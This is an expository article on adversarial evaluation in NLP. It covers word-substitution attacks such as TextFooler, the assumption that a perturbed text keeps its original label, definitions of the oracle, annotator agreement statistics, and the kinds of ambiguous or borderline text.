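# Ambiguous perturbed text and the human oracle in adversarial NLP evaluation

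## Adversarial tests for text and the assumption that the label survives

In natural language processing (NLP), an adversarial test measures how easily a small edit to a text changes a system's answer. The tester takes a text that the system gets right, swaps a word or adds a typo, and runs the system again. If the answer changes, the tester counts an error. This count assumes label preservation, meaning that the edited text has the same correct answer as the original. The source of correct answers is called the oracle, and for language it is usually human judgement. A person could read the edited text and judge whether the original answer still fits, but the programs that generate the edits do not include this check.

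The small edit is called a perturbation, and a perturbed text that makes the system answer wrongly is called an adversarial example. Both terms come from research on images, as does the assumption that the edit leaves the correct label unchanged.

### Two tasks

Most of these tests use text classification, in which a model reads a text and picks one label from a fixed list. A dataset stores one correct label for each text.

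In sentiment analysis, the texts are reviews and the labels are "positive" and "negative". In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first. The label is "entailment" if it follows, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise does neither. For example, "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" entails that a runner wants to head for the finish line. The best-known NLI dataset, SNLI, holds 570,000 such pairs. Its sentences are very short, with hypotheses averaging about nine words, so changing one word alters a large part of a hypothesis.

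### A word-substitution attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack program called TextFooler. The models it attacked are now old (BERT, the strongest of them, dates from 2018), but the procedure shows clearly where the label comes from. TextFooler has no access to the model's internals and can only submit texts and read the predicted label and the model's confidence in it.

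1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. For a text $X$ with label $Y$, the importance of word $w$ is $I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$, where $F_Y$ is the confidence in $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without $w$. If the deletion alone changes the answer, the program adds the rise in confidence for the new label. It then drops function words such as "the" and "none" from the ranking.
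2. **Try substitutes.** Beginning with the most important word, the program fetches up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors (lists of numbers that place similar words close together). It keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. **Check similarity.** It puts each candidate into the sentence, and a second model scores how close the new sentence is in meaning to the old one. Candidates below a threshold $\epsilon$ drop out. The published pseudocode makes this comparison with the sentence as edited so far, while the accompanying prose describes a comparison with the original. The difference matters when several small shifts add up.
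4. **Query the model.** If any surviving candidate changes the model's answer, the program keeps the one with the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence in $Y$ most and goes on to the next word.

One negative review in the test data read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which flipped the model's answer. Most readers would call both versions negative, so the attack found a real fault in the model.

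The program receives the correct label $Y$ once, with the original text, and compares the model's answer with that same $Y$ after every substitution. It therefore applies the original label to the edited text before anyone has read the edited text. The paper's formal definition of a valid adversarial example does not require a reader either. It requires only that the model's answer differ from its answer on the original and that the similarity score reach $\epsilon$. Neither condition mentions the correct label of the edited text. Jin and colleagues did list unchanged human answers among their aims, and they later had two native speakers label a sample from each of two datasets, but those answers did not affect the attack scores.

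Their error analysis includes a case where the copied label is wrong. The premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". If "kid" in the hypothesis is changed to "girl", the sensible answer becomes neutral, because the premise doesn't specify the child's sex. A model that answers "neutral" is then right, but it counts as fooled under the stopping rule.

Other attacks search differently but also assume that the edited text keeps the original label. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) kept a population of 60 edited versions of a text and recombined the most damaging ones for up to 20 rounds, stopping if the model gave a chosen wrong answer. In one film review, "terrible" became "horrific" and "horrifying", and the model's prediction changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence.

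### Other kinds of edit

Word substitution is one kind of attack among several. Typo attacks change, drop or swap letters inside words. Paraphrase attacks reword a whole sentence, for instance by translating it into another language and back. Distractor attacks keep the original wording and add a misleading sentence. Jia and Liang did this in 2017 by appending a sentence to the paragraphs of a reading-comprehension test.

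The distractor case shows that preserving a text's meaning is different from preserving its label, a distinction Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) draw in their survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*. An added sentence changes what the text conveys but can leave the right answer unchanged. Replacing "kid" with "girl" alters the meaning only slightly but changes the right answer.

### Two scores

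Suppose a test set has $N$ texts. The model classifies $C$ of them correctly before any edit, and for $S$ of those $C$ the attack finds an edit that changes the answer. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{C - S}{N}.$$

If a model classifies eight of ten reviews correctly and an attack succeeds on six of those eight, the attack success rate is 6/8, or 75%. The model still classifies two of the ten correctly, so accuracy under attack is 20%, down from 80%. Reviews that the model misclassified before the attack lower its accuracy but are excluded from the success rate. Accuracy under attack equals original accuracy times (1 − success rate), so either score can be calculated from the other if the original accuracy is known.

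On IMDB film reviews, Jin and colleagues cut the accuracy of an older type of neural network from 89.8% to 0.3%, an attack success rate of 99.7%, and that of BERT from 90.9% to 13.6%. These results depend on how much the attacker may edit. Alzantot and colleagues capped edits at 20% of the words in a review and 25% in an NLI hypothesis, and counted any attack that exceeded the cap as a failure. Their success rates were 97% on reviews and 70% on NLI, and they noted that a looser cap would have raised these rates but lowered the quality of the texts.

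The survey by Wang and colleagues gives a general definition of robust accuracy as the share of perturbed pairs $(x', y')$ for which the model's answer on $x'$ equals $y'$. Unlike the two formulas above, this definition includes the edited text's own label, $y'$, so someone has to supply it. Most studies set $y' = y$, an assumption that Wang and colleagues warn "might not always hold". They cite, among others, Morris and colleagues (2020), who had called for closer checks on the validity of edited texts.

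### Where the assumption came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for images. Given an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$, measured by $\lVert r \rVert_2$, that makes the classifier output $l$ for $x + r$ while keeping pixel values in range. The search puts no condition on what $x + r$ actually shows. They assumed that "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", which is hard to dispute for changes of this size because the altered images were difficult to tell from the originals even side by side.

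A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the premise a stronger justification. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier therefore has no good reason to respond when every pixel changes by less than that. The argument assumes that the problem has "well-separated classes".

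The rounding argument does not cover all the experiments in the same paper. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above the rounding step. They instead defended these changes by arguing that the images are in effect ink or no ink and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. So even with images, the guarantee soon depended on what human observers could do. They also acknowledged that when a model trains on altered images, a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human one.

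Work on images still starts from changes that people cannot see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, introduces adversarial examples with a pair of inputs that look like the same picture to a human.

Text has no equivalent of a pixel change smaller than the rounding step. A sentence is a string of separate symbols, and the smallest possible edit replaces one symbol with another. Alzantot and colleagues write that in language "all changes are perceptible" and that a single word can drastically alter a document's meaning. Distance is also harder to define in text. Two images can be compared by adding up their pixel differences, but the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that measurement is less straightforward for text and that people may notice even small changes.

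The exception is edits that change the model's input but not the text the reader sees, such as inserting a zero-width space inside a word or replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а". The argument from images applies almost unchanged to these edits, but it does not apply to synonyms.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argued in *Elephant in the Room* that label preservation has to be a separate requirement for adversarial text. An adversarial image has to fool the classifier and look like the original, and if it looks like the original, it keeps its label. In text, swapping "good" and "tolerable" can leave a sentence similar enough to pass but may change its sentiment. Without the separate requirement, attacks become trivial, because a program could replace "amazing" with "awful" and claim a success whenever the model correctly changed its answer. Xu and colleagues also held that no automatic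 score can check the requirement, since whether a label survives is "inherently a human decision".

The field knew of the problem early. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) state as a general rule that a perturbation "should not change the true class label". They also acknowledge that edits to text can change the meaning so much that people cannot give the correct answer either. The similarity threshold in TextFooler's third step took the place of invisibility. Such a threshold measures how close two sentences are, but not where the boundary between two labels lies.

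### Robustness tests in 2026

Tests of large language models still depend on edits that the test designers declare harmless. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies typos, extra spaces, padding characters, added context and paraphrases to widely used benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice exams. It calls an edit semantics-preserving if the edit leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find it. It then scores responses against the original answer key.

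Unlike the early attack papers, this study checked on a broad sample whether the label survives. A language model acting as judge reviewed 100 items for each pairing of benchmark and edit type, and three expert annotators labelled 35 items per pairing for the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted function words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases, so the drops in accuracy are hard to attribute to lost information. The most damaging edit in each group lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 5.1 points for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, averaged over six benchmarks and four groups of edits.

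Exam questions are a favourable case for assuming that the label survives. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), an IBM Research software catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families, gives the example "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" The misspelt "off" changed one model's answer from wind to snow. Wind is not precipitation however the question is spelt, so the original answer can safely be copied. The sentiment of a review depends on its wording, so assuming that its label survives needs more support.

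The catalogue describes its edits as semantics-preserving, and Tran tested this by having a language model compare 313 pairs of original and edited texts. By this measure, all the formatting changes and padding preserved meaning, but the rate for word-level edits, which include typos and synonyms, was only 0.74. The texts came from just six inputs, so 0.74 is not a general rate. It does suggest that the label "semantics-preserving" is more reliable for formatting changes than for word-level edits.

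### Several annotators, one label

When researchers do ask people to label a text, they usually ask several, because any one reader can make a mistake. This annotator panel stands in for the oracle. The simplest way to get one label from the panel is majority vote, which takes the label that more than half of the annotators chose. If three annotators choose among three labels, each may choose a different one, leaving no majority.

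The vote hides how divided the panel was. Suppose three annotators label four reviews:

| Review | Positive votes | Negative votes | Majority label | Share of annotator pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | positive | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | positive | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | negative | 1/3 |
| D | 0 | 3 | negative | 1 |

All four reviews come out with a label, and in a dataset B looks as settled as A.

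Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, measures how well a panel agrees over a whole set of texts. It starts from the average in the last column, $\bar{P}$, here 2/3. Some of that agreement would arise even if the annotators guessed, so kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $\bar{P}_e$. To get it, square each label's share of all the votes and add the squares. Half of the twelve votes above are positive and half negative, so $\bar{P}_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Then

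$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e} = \frac{0.667 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.33.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give.

The chance correction can mislead when one label dominates. If the panel had voted 3–0 for "positive" on three reviews and 2–1 on the fourth, the pairs would agree 83% of the time. But because eleven of the twelve votes would be positive, chance agreement would be about 85%, and kappa would be slightly below zero. A low kappa may therefore reflect a lopsided set of texts, a divided panel, or both. Kappa is also a single figure for the whole set, so readers cannot tell from it which texts the annotators disagreed about.

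## What "the oracle" means: an ideal labeller, a panel of people, a dataset label

Papers on adversarial tests use "oracle" for an ideal judge who never makes a mistake, for a panel of people who vote on a label, and for the single label the dataset stores, even when the panel splits 2–1 over a review. All three give the same answer on easy texts but can differ on harder ones, so a model may be right by one oracle and wrong by another.

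### The oracle problem in software testing

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in software testing in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. A computer can generate test inputs in bulk, but checking the outputs is harder, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. Unless someone has written down exactly what the program should do, a person often has to inspect each result.

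Barr and colleagues distinguish two oracles. A working oracle, $D$, accepts or rejects a run of the program, but may give no verdict on some runs. The ground truth oracle, $G$, gives the correct verdict on every run. $G$ is available only in trivial cases, but it helps describe how $D$ can fail. $D$ is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$.

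The label copied in a text attack is a working oracle in this sense. The change from "kid" to "girl" shows that it is neither sound nor complete, because a tester who still scores the model against "entailment" accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one.

Software testers sometimes use a vote too. They run several independently written versions of a program on the same input and accept an output if enough versions agree on it. An annotator panel does the same with readers in place of programs, and its agreement likewise proves little if everyone makes the same mistake.

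Metamorphic testing is another way around the problem. It checks relations between outputs when no correct output is known. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a 1998 technical report. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). A tester may not know whether that is right, but does know that $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$. The tester runs the program again on $\pi - 12$ and compares the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, although the tester still doesn't know the true value or which output is wrong.

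The relation can also be an inequality. Adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380. Some relations have preconditions. Swapping the start and destination should leave the length of a shortest route unchanged, but only if every road runs both ways. On a map with one-way streets, a correct program would fail this test.

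A typical attack on a text classifier is a metamorphic test whose relation is that a small edit should not change the label. This relation is the test's weak point because, unlike the sine identity, which is a theorem, it is an assumption that holds for some edits and fails for others. Passing the test also proves little, since a classifier that labels every text "positive" always passes.

### Three things called the oracle

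In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) pair a classifier, $f_1$, with an oracle, $f_2$, and give human eyes as their example of an oracle. Later papers define the oracle more precisely, but not all in the same way.

**The ideal labeller.** La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, define an oracle $\Omega$ that is never wrong. It solves a task for every text $s$ that belongs to the task, written $\Omega \models s$, and rejects every text that does not, written $\Omega \not\models s$. For film reviews, $\Omega$ labels "the movie was good" positive and rejects a recipe for mushroom risotto. An ordinary classifier cannot reject a text, so it would label the recipe positive or negative. This oracle is an idealisation, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska say that in practice humans serve as the oracle.

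**The labelling function.** Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, work with images and write the oracle as a function:

$$\mathcal{O} : \mathbb{R}^d \to \{1, \dots, C\} \cup \{\bot\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{R}^d$ is the set of all possible images, each a list of $d$ numbers. For text, the set of all strings would replace it. The function gives each input exactly one of $C$ classes or the symbol $\bot$, a "garbage class" for inputs that cannot be labelled. Tramèr and colleagues also assume that the dataset labels are correct before any edit, so $\mathcal{O}(x) = y$ for every item drawn from the data.

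**The working substitute.** Neither of these oracles is available to a researcher, who has to use a stored label or ask people. If $n$ people label a text and $n_k$ of them choose label $k$, a vote with threshold $\tau$ gives

$$P_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } n_k / n > \tau, \\ \text{no label} & \text{if no label passes.} \end{cases}$$

A threshold of at least one half ensures that two labels cannot both pass. Tramèr and colleagues used 70%. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of altered digits. They asked ten people and took the most common label, however small its lead. The cheapest substitute is to ask nobody and give the edited text the label $y$ that the dataset stores for the original.

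Three short texts show where these oracles differ. The votes in the last column are invented.

| Text | Ideal labeller | Labelling function | Ten readers, 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The plot is dull and the acting is worse." | negative | negative | 10–0 for negative: negative |
| A recipe for mushroom risotto | rejected | $\bot$ | 5–5 if they must choose: no label |
| "A tolerable way to spend a wet afternoon." | positive or negative, whichever is correct | positive, negative or $\bot$ | 6–4 for positive: no label |

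The borderline review is a problem for all three kinds of oracle. It expresses a judgement about a film, so it belongs to the task and the ideal labeller must answer rather than reject it. That answer is correct by definition, but the definition assumes that a correct answer exists, which is in doubt here.

The labelling function could return $\bot$, but it would then give the same output for a lukewarm review that divides its readers and a recipe, which isn't a review. The panel has a similar problem, because "no label" covers both its 6–4 vote on the review and its 5–5 vote on the recipe. Lowering the threshold to a simple majority makes the review positive, while requiring unanimity leaves it unlabelled. If an attack produced the review by changing "good" to "tolerable", the dataset label copied from the original sentence is "positive" regardless of how people read the new version.

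How a split vote is counted also depends on the research question. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether an edit had changed the label, and counted a success only when more than 70% of people agreed on a new one. Under that rule, an image that divides people 6–4 counts as a failed attempt, as does an image that everyone still gives the original label.

The choice of substitute can greatly affect the results. Rauter and colleagues took a network that classified 99.9% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly and trained it further on 500 altered digits. When the altered digits carried labels copied from the originals, accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%. With labels from the ten people, it fell only to 95.0%. The case is extreme because the alterations were meant to turn one digit into another, so many copied labels were bound to be wrong.

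### The broad definition and the relaxed one

With an oracle in place, the broad definition of an adversarial example is short. It is any input $x^*$ that someone has constructed so that

$$f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*),$$

where $f$ is the model. The input need not resemble any earlier one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt a definition of this kind, while noting that the literature has no consistent one. So does Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, who says that he coined the term while helping to write the paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

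Taken literally, the formula makes every off-task text an adversarial example. A classifier cannot output $\bot$, so any label it gives the risotto recipe differs from the oracle's. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring the model to match the oracle only on inputs that the oracle assigns to a class. Whether a classifier can be wrong about a borderline text then depends on whether the oracle labels that text $\bot$. If it does, neither answer is an error, but otherwise one of the two must be.

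The relaxed definition starts from an input that the model gets right, $f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x) = y$, and counts $x^*$ as an adversarial example if

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert x^* - x \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The second condition keeps the edit small, in text through a similarity threshold or a cap on the number of changed words. The definition applies the oracle only to the original input and relies on the assumption that $\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$.

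In the "kid" and "girl" case, the relaxed definition penalises a model for correctly switching to "neutral" and makes a model that wrongly stays with "entailment" look robust. The broad definition counts the "entailment" answer as an error.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare the model's new answer with:

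- the correct label of the edited input (the "error region" definition);
- the correct label of the original input ("corrupted instance");
- the model's own answer to the original input ("prediction change").

When the model classified the original input correctly, the last two definitions are the same test. They match the error-region definition only if nearby inputs always share a correct label. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity", and it does not hold in general.

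Without truth proximity, even a perfect classifier can look fragile. Suppose inputs are two bits, the correct answer is "yes" only for 11, and the classifier follows exactly this rule. It makes no errors, so no perturbation can cause one, and its robustness under the error-region definition is infinite. Under the prediction-change definition, its robustness is the average number of flips needed to change its answer. One flip is enough on 11, 10 and 01, and two are needed on 00, so the average is 1.25. Diochnos and colleagues derive the general formula $|h|/2 + 2^{-|h|}$ for rules like this one, where $|h|$ is the number of bits the rule checks.

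*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) closes part of this gap with a stricter rule, which counts a perturbation as adversarial only if the model's answer changes while a reference classifier puts the original and edited inputs in the same class. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under this rule, but someone has to supply the reference answer for the edited input.

Most researchers settled for the relaxed definition because of that requirement. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the error-region definition "typically not measurable", since perturbed inputs usually have no labels. Goodfellow explains that having people label every attack image is slow and expensive, so researchers copy labels from nearby images that already have them. He says the limit on the size of the edit is meant to keep the copied label correct, and should be as large as possible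 while still doing so. He considers it a misconception that the limit is meant to make the edit invisible.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that illustrates how much work the broad definition requires. Attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, so human judges had to examine every submission. The judges could also answer "ambiguous / not obvious", and an attack counted only if they agreed unanimously on the correct class. The rules limited each team to ten attacks a day because of the labour involved. Defenders could appeal against the judges' verdict. A human panel would be too slow to check every step of an automatic search that tries dozens of substitutes for each word.

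The relaxed definition is a reasonable way to save money. Diochnos and colleagues accept that researchers may need it as an approximation when the new label is unavailable, but they keep the error-region version as the definition.

### Judgement as evidence or as the standard

If the broad definition is right, it matters what makes the oracle's answer correct. People may be reporting a label that the text has regardless of what they say, or their judgement may give the text its label.

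Goodfellow takes the first view for object recognition. He writes that human labellers may be the best approximation available, but "human perception is not the definition of truth". He once photographed an apple inside a mesh bag. An image model tagged the picture only as "material". His family could tell it was fruit and their best guess was an apple, but they weren't sure. Goodfellow knew it was an apple because he had taken the picture.

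Barr and colleagues mention in passing that one could argue philosophically for the second view, that human oracles are both sound and complete. Correctness would then become "a subjective human assessment". Neither view suits every labelling task.

Arithmetic clearly fits the ideal-labeller meaning of "the oracle". If Ana has 12 apples and gives away 5, she has 7 left, even if most of a panel says 8. If readers agree on what the question means but disagree about the answer, somebody has made a mistake, and checking the sum will show who.

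Entailment depends partly on logic and partly on usage. "A kid with red hat is running" logically entails "a kid is running", and an annotator who denies it has misread the sentences. But whether a runner who "strives for the finish line" wants to head for it depends on how English speakers use "strive". Speakers settle that question collectively, so the votes of three annotators are only evidence from a small sample. If the annotators disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the usage may be unsettled.

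With sentiment, the answer depends on what "positive" describes. If it describes the writer's opinion, the ten readers are guessing at a fact, since whoever called a film "a tolerable way to spend a wet afternoon" presumably knew whether they had liked it. Either the six or the four are then wrong. If "positive" describes the impression the text makes on readers, the 6–4 split is the result, with no hidden fact behind it. Asking a hundred more people would measure the split more precisely but would not turn it into a single label.

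Toxicity also raises the question of whose judgement counts. If a comment is toxic when it breaks a written rule, such as a ban on slurs, annotators apply the rule and can get it wrong. If it is toxic when it hurts the people it is about, their reactions determine whether it is toxic, and a panel of outsiders can only estimate those reactions. A panel that includes both outsiders and the people targeted may disagree without anyone having made a mistake.

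A defensible version of the second view has to rely on what competent readers would say after reading carefully. If whatever a panel said were correct, a careless click would be correct too. Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage and disguises deceive people, and that perturbed images can fool people who have little time to look. The standard of careful reading is again partly ideal, but unlike La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's oracle, it allows for careful readers who never settle on one answer.

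Machine-edited text makes the choice harder to avoid. A real review has an author whose opinion could determine its label, but a sentence reworded by TextFooler wasn't written to express anyone's opinion. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the label is still the original author's opinion, which the edit has merely obscured. This makes sense for typos, where readers try to recover what the author meant, but less sense when "good" has become "tolerable", because readers see an ordinary sentence and have no reason to suspect that a word was replaced. For edits of that kind, a copied label is in effect a prediction, possibly wrong, of what careful readers would say about the new sentence.

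## The different ways a text can be borderline

Careful readers may disagree about how to label an edited sentence, and a researcher can't tell why from a 6–4 vote alone. The sentence may have two meanings, or one meaning that falls near the edge of a category. It may mix praise with blame, depend on something the readers don't know, or make no sense. It may also be clear, and four readers may have mislabeled it.

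| Cause of the split | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "There will be other interesting seminars." | "There will be more interesting seminars." |
| Vagueness | "The acting is good." | "The acting is adequate." |
| Mixed content | "Great cast, simple plot." | "Great cast, simplistic plot." |
| Missing context | "Just as good as her last film." | "Just like her last film." |
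| Damaged text | "A tender film." | "A tinder fill." |
| Annotator mistake | "Everyone will like this film." | "No one will dislike this film." |

The seminar sentence is an NLI hypothesis, and its premise mentions interesting seminars next quarter. The other examples are invented film reviews for a classifier that must label each one "positive" or "negative".

Treating all these cases as one category works badly. In 2018, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues added a "Complicated" label to sentiment analysis for texts that divided annotators. Their models had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.16 on that label. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, attribute the low score to the variety of texts under the label.

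### Ambiguity and vagueness

An ambiguous text has more than one meaning. In the seminar example, "more" can modify "seminars", meaning that further interesting seminars are coming, or "interesting", meaning that the coming seminars are more interesting than this one. The premise entails the first claim and leaves the second open, so the label is entailment on the first reading and neutral on the second.

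A vague text has one meaning, but the category it might belong to has no sharp boundary. "The acting is adequate" is easy to understand, but it is unclear whether such faint approval counts as positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* illustrates the difference between ambiguity and vagueness with "bat", which has several meanings, and "bald", which has one meaning but no clear cut-off.

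The test in the same encyclopedia's entry on *Vagueness* is whether a speaker can settle the matter by explaining which meaning they intended. This resolves an ambiguity but not a borderline case. Whoever wrote "more interesting seminars" can say which reading is right. But even if the reviewer describes exactly how much they liked the acting, it will still be unclear whether that counts as "positive".

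A word can also be general without being ambiguous. "Kid" has one meaning that covers both boys and girls, so it leaves the child's sex open. This is why changing "kid" to "girl" in the earlier NLI example clearly changed the label to neutral instead of making the text borderline.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, tested how far ambiguity explains split votes. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, contains 1,645 NLI pairs. About 35% are ambiguous, and each of these comes with rewrites that spell out its different readings. Nine crowdworkers chose a single label for each ambiguous pair, then judged whether each rewrite was a possible reading, and finally labelled the pair again with each rewrite in place.

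The workers' agreement on the ambiguous pairs was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.12), but it rose to 0.67 once the rewrites spelt out the readings. A seminar pair like the one above split the workers 7–2 between entailment and neutral, but all nine chose entailment for one rewrite and neutral for the other. The workers also accepted 96.7% of the genuine readings as possible, but this is weaker evidence because they accepted 46.7% of the decoys too, although some of these machine-made paraphrases may have been fair.

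When a text has two meanings, adding annotators would only measure which one comes to mind first. Instructions that let annotators label each meaning separately would remove most of the disagreement. A reader who was sure of the answer may notice the second meaning after a longer look and become less certain.

With vagueness, more annotators measure the split more precisely but don't remove it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* models "tall" with a threshold that varies along a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If each reader has a threshold of their own, the share who call a man of height $x$ tall is

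$$P(\text{tall} \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - 180}{5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. A thousand readers would trace this curve accurately, but the curve has no step at which "tall" begins.

Jiang and de Marneffe give an example from MNLI, an NLI dataset with more varied text than SNLI. The premise says a venue, possibly a stadium, is not large enough because it only holds about forty thousand people. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. Forty thousand is a lot of people, but perhaps not for a stadium.

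An instruction such as "count faint praise as positive" would make annotators agree by changing the question they are asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a two-headed man who loses one head. Someone can declare that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but they are then no longer using the word in its ordinary sense. Such a change may be acceptable in a benchmark, provided the model gets the same instruction.

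Further inquiry can settle some borderline cases. For example, a boy may look like a borderline case of obesity until someone calculates his body mass index. The encyclopedia calls such cases "relative" and those that no inquiry could settle "absolute". It also reports a warning against giving up too soon. One can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, even though the question sounds unanswerable.

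"Borderline" probably has borderline cases of its own, though some philosophers deny this. If it does, any agreement threshold that separates clear texts from borderline ones, such as 70%, is a convention. It can also be hard to tell ambiguity from vagueness. Jiang and de Marneffe discuss the premise "Then he sobered" with the hypothesis "He was drunk". Because a person can sober up from alcohol or from other drugs, Jiang and de Marneffe leave open whether "sober" has two meanings or one meaning with an unstated substance.

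### Mixed content and missing context

The review "Great cast, simplistic plot" clearly praises the cast and clearly criticises the plot, but the task allows only one label. More annotators would show how people weigh a cast against a plot. More reading time would help only annotators who missed half of the sentence. Better instructions would help more, for example by asking for a separate label for each aspect. Asking for the writer's overall verdict would work less well, since the review doesn't give one.

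NLI has similar cases. In one pair that Jiang and de Marneffe discuss, the premise is that magnet schools unfortunately began to undo desegregation in Charlotte, and the hypothesis is that desegregation was ending "thanks to" those schools. The sentences describe the same event but express different attitudes toward it. Of 100 annotators, 81 chose entailment, 6 neutral and 13 contradiction.

The review "Just like her last film" is praise if the writer liked that film and a complaint if not. *Ambiguity* (Bach, 1998) lists inexplicitness among the things people may confuse with ambiguity, and this review is inexplicit. Its meaning is clear, but it leaves out the writer's opinion of the earlier film, which the label depends on. More annotators or a longer look would only produce more guesses about that opinion.

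Sometimes a text is borderline because the task guidelines leave out an assumption that the label depends on. One premise in Jiang and de Marneffe's sample states that Nur Jahan, Jahangir's wife, built something for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister. The hypothesis states that her husband held that office. The two sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same holder of the office, but both men could have served at different times. The guidelines didn't specify which to assume, and of 100 annotators, 24 chose entailment, 45 neutral and 31 contradiction.

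NLI labels also require a hypothesis that can be true or false, and a question is neither. For the premise "Where is art?" and the hypothesis "What is the place of virtue?", 59 annotators chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction. Clearer guidelines could settle how to label both pairs.

Adding context is a less reliable remedy. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested it by replacing one word in Wikipedia sentences with a related one, such as an antonym or a more general term. Raters judged the two words alone, the two sentences, or the new sentence against a full paragraph. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. One explanation is that readers share default interpretations when they know little, and extra detail gives them more room to draw different inferences. Longer texts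 are also more tiring to judge, which may add to the variance. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat the result as exploratory.

### Damaged text and annotator mistakes

"A tinder fill" makes no sense as a review, but some readers may guess that it was originally "a tender film". Giving annotators more time helps if they can still work out the original, and adding more annotators would show how many people can. The instructions need to specify whether annotators should reconstruct the text or mark it as unreadable.

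If annotators can't reject a text, they may agree on a label for something they don't understand. In one MNLI example, the premise is the fragment "profit rather" and the hypothesis is "Our profit has not been good." Ninety of 100 annotators chose "neutral", probably because it was the closest available way to say that the premise gave them no basis for a judgment. Annotators who must choose between "positive" and "negative" don't have a neutral option.

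A clear text can look borderline in the vote count if some annotators misread it. "No one will dislike this film" is clear praise, but a hurried annotator may see "no one" and "dislike" and choose "negative". More annotators will usually outvote that mistake, unless most people misread the sentence in the same way. A second look is enough to correct it. Better instructions help only if the annotator misunderstood the task.

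### Unedited texts that divide readers

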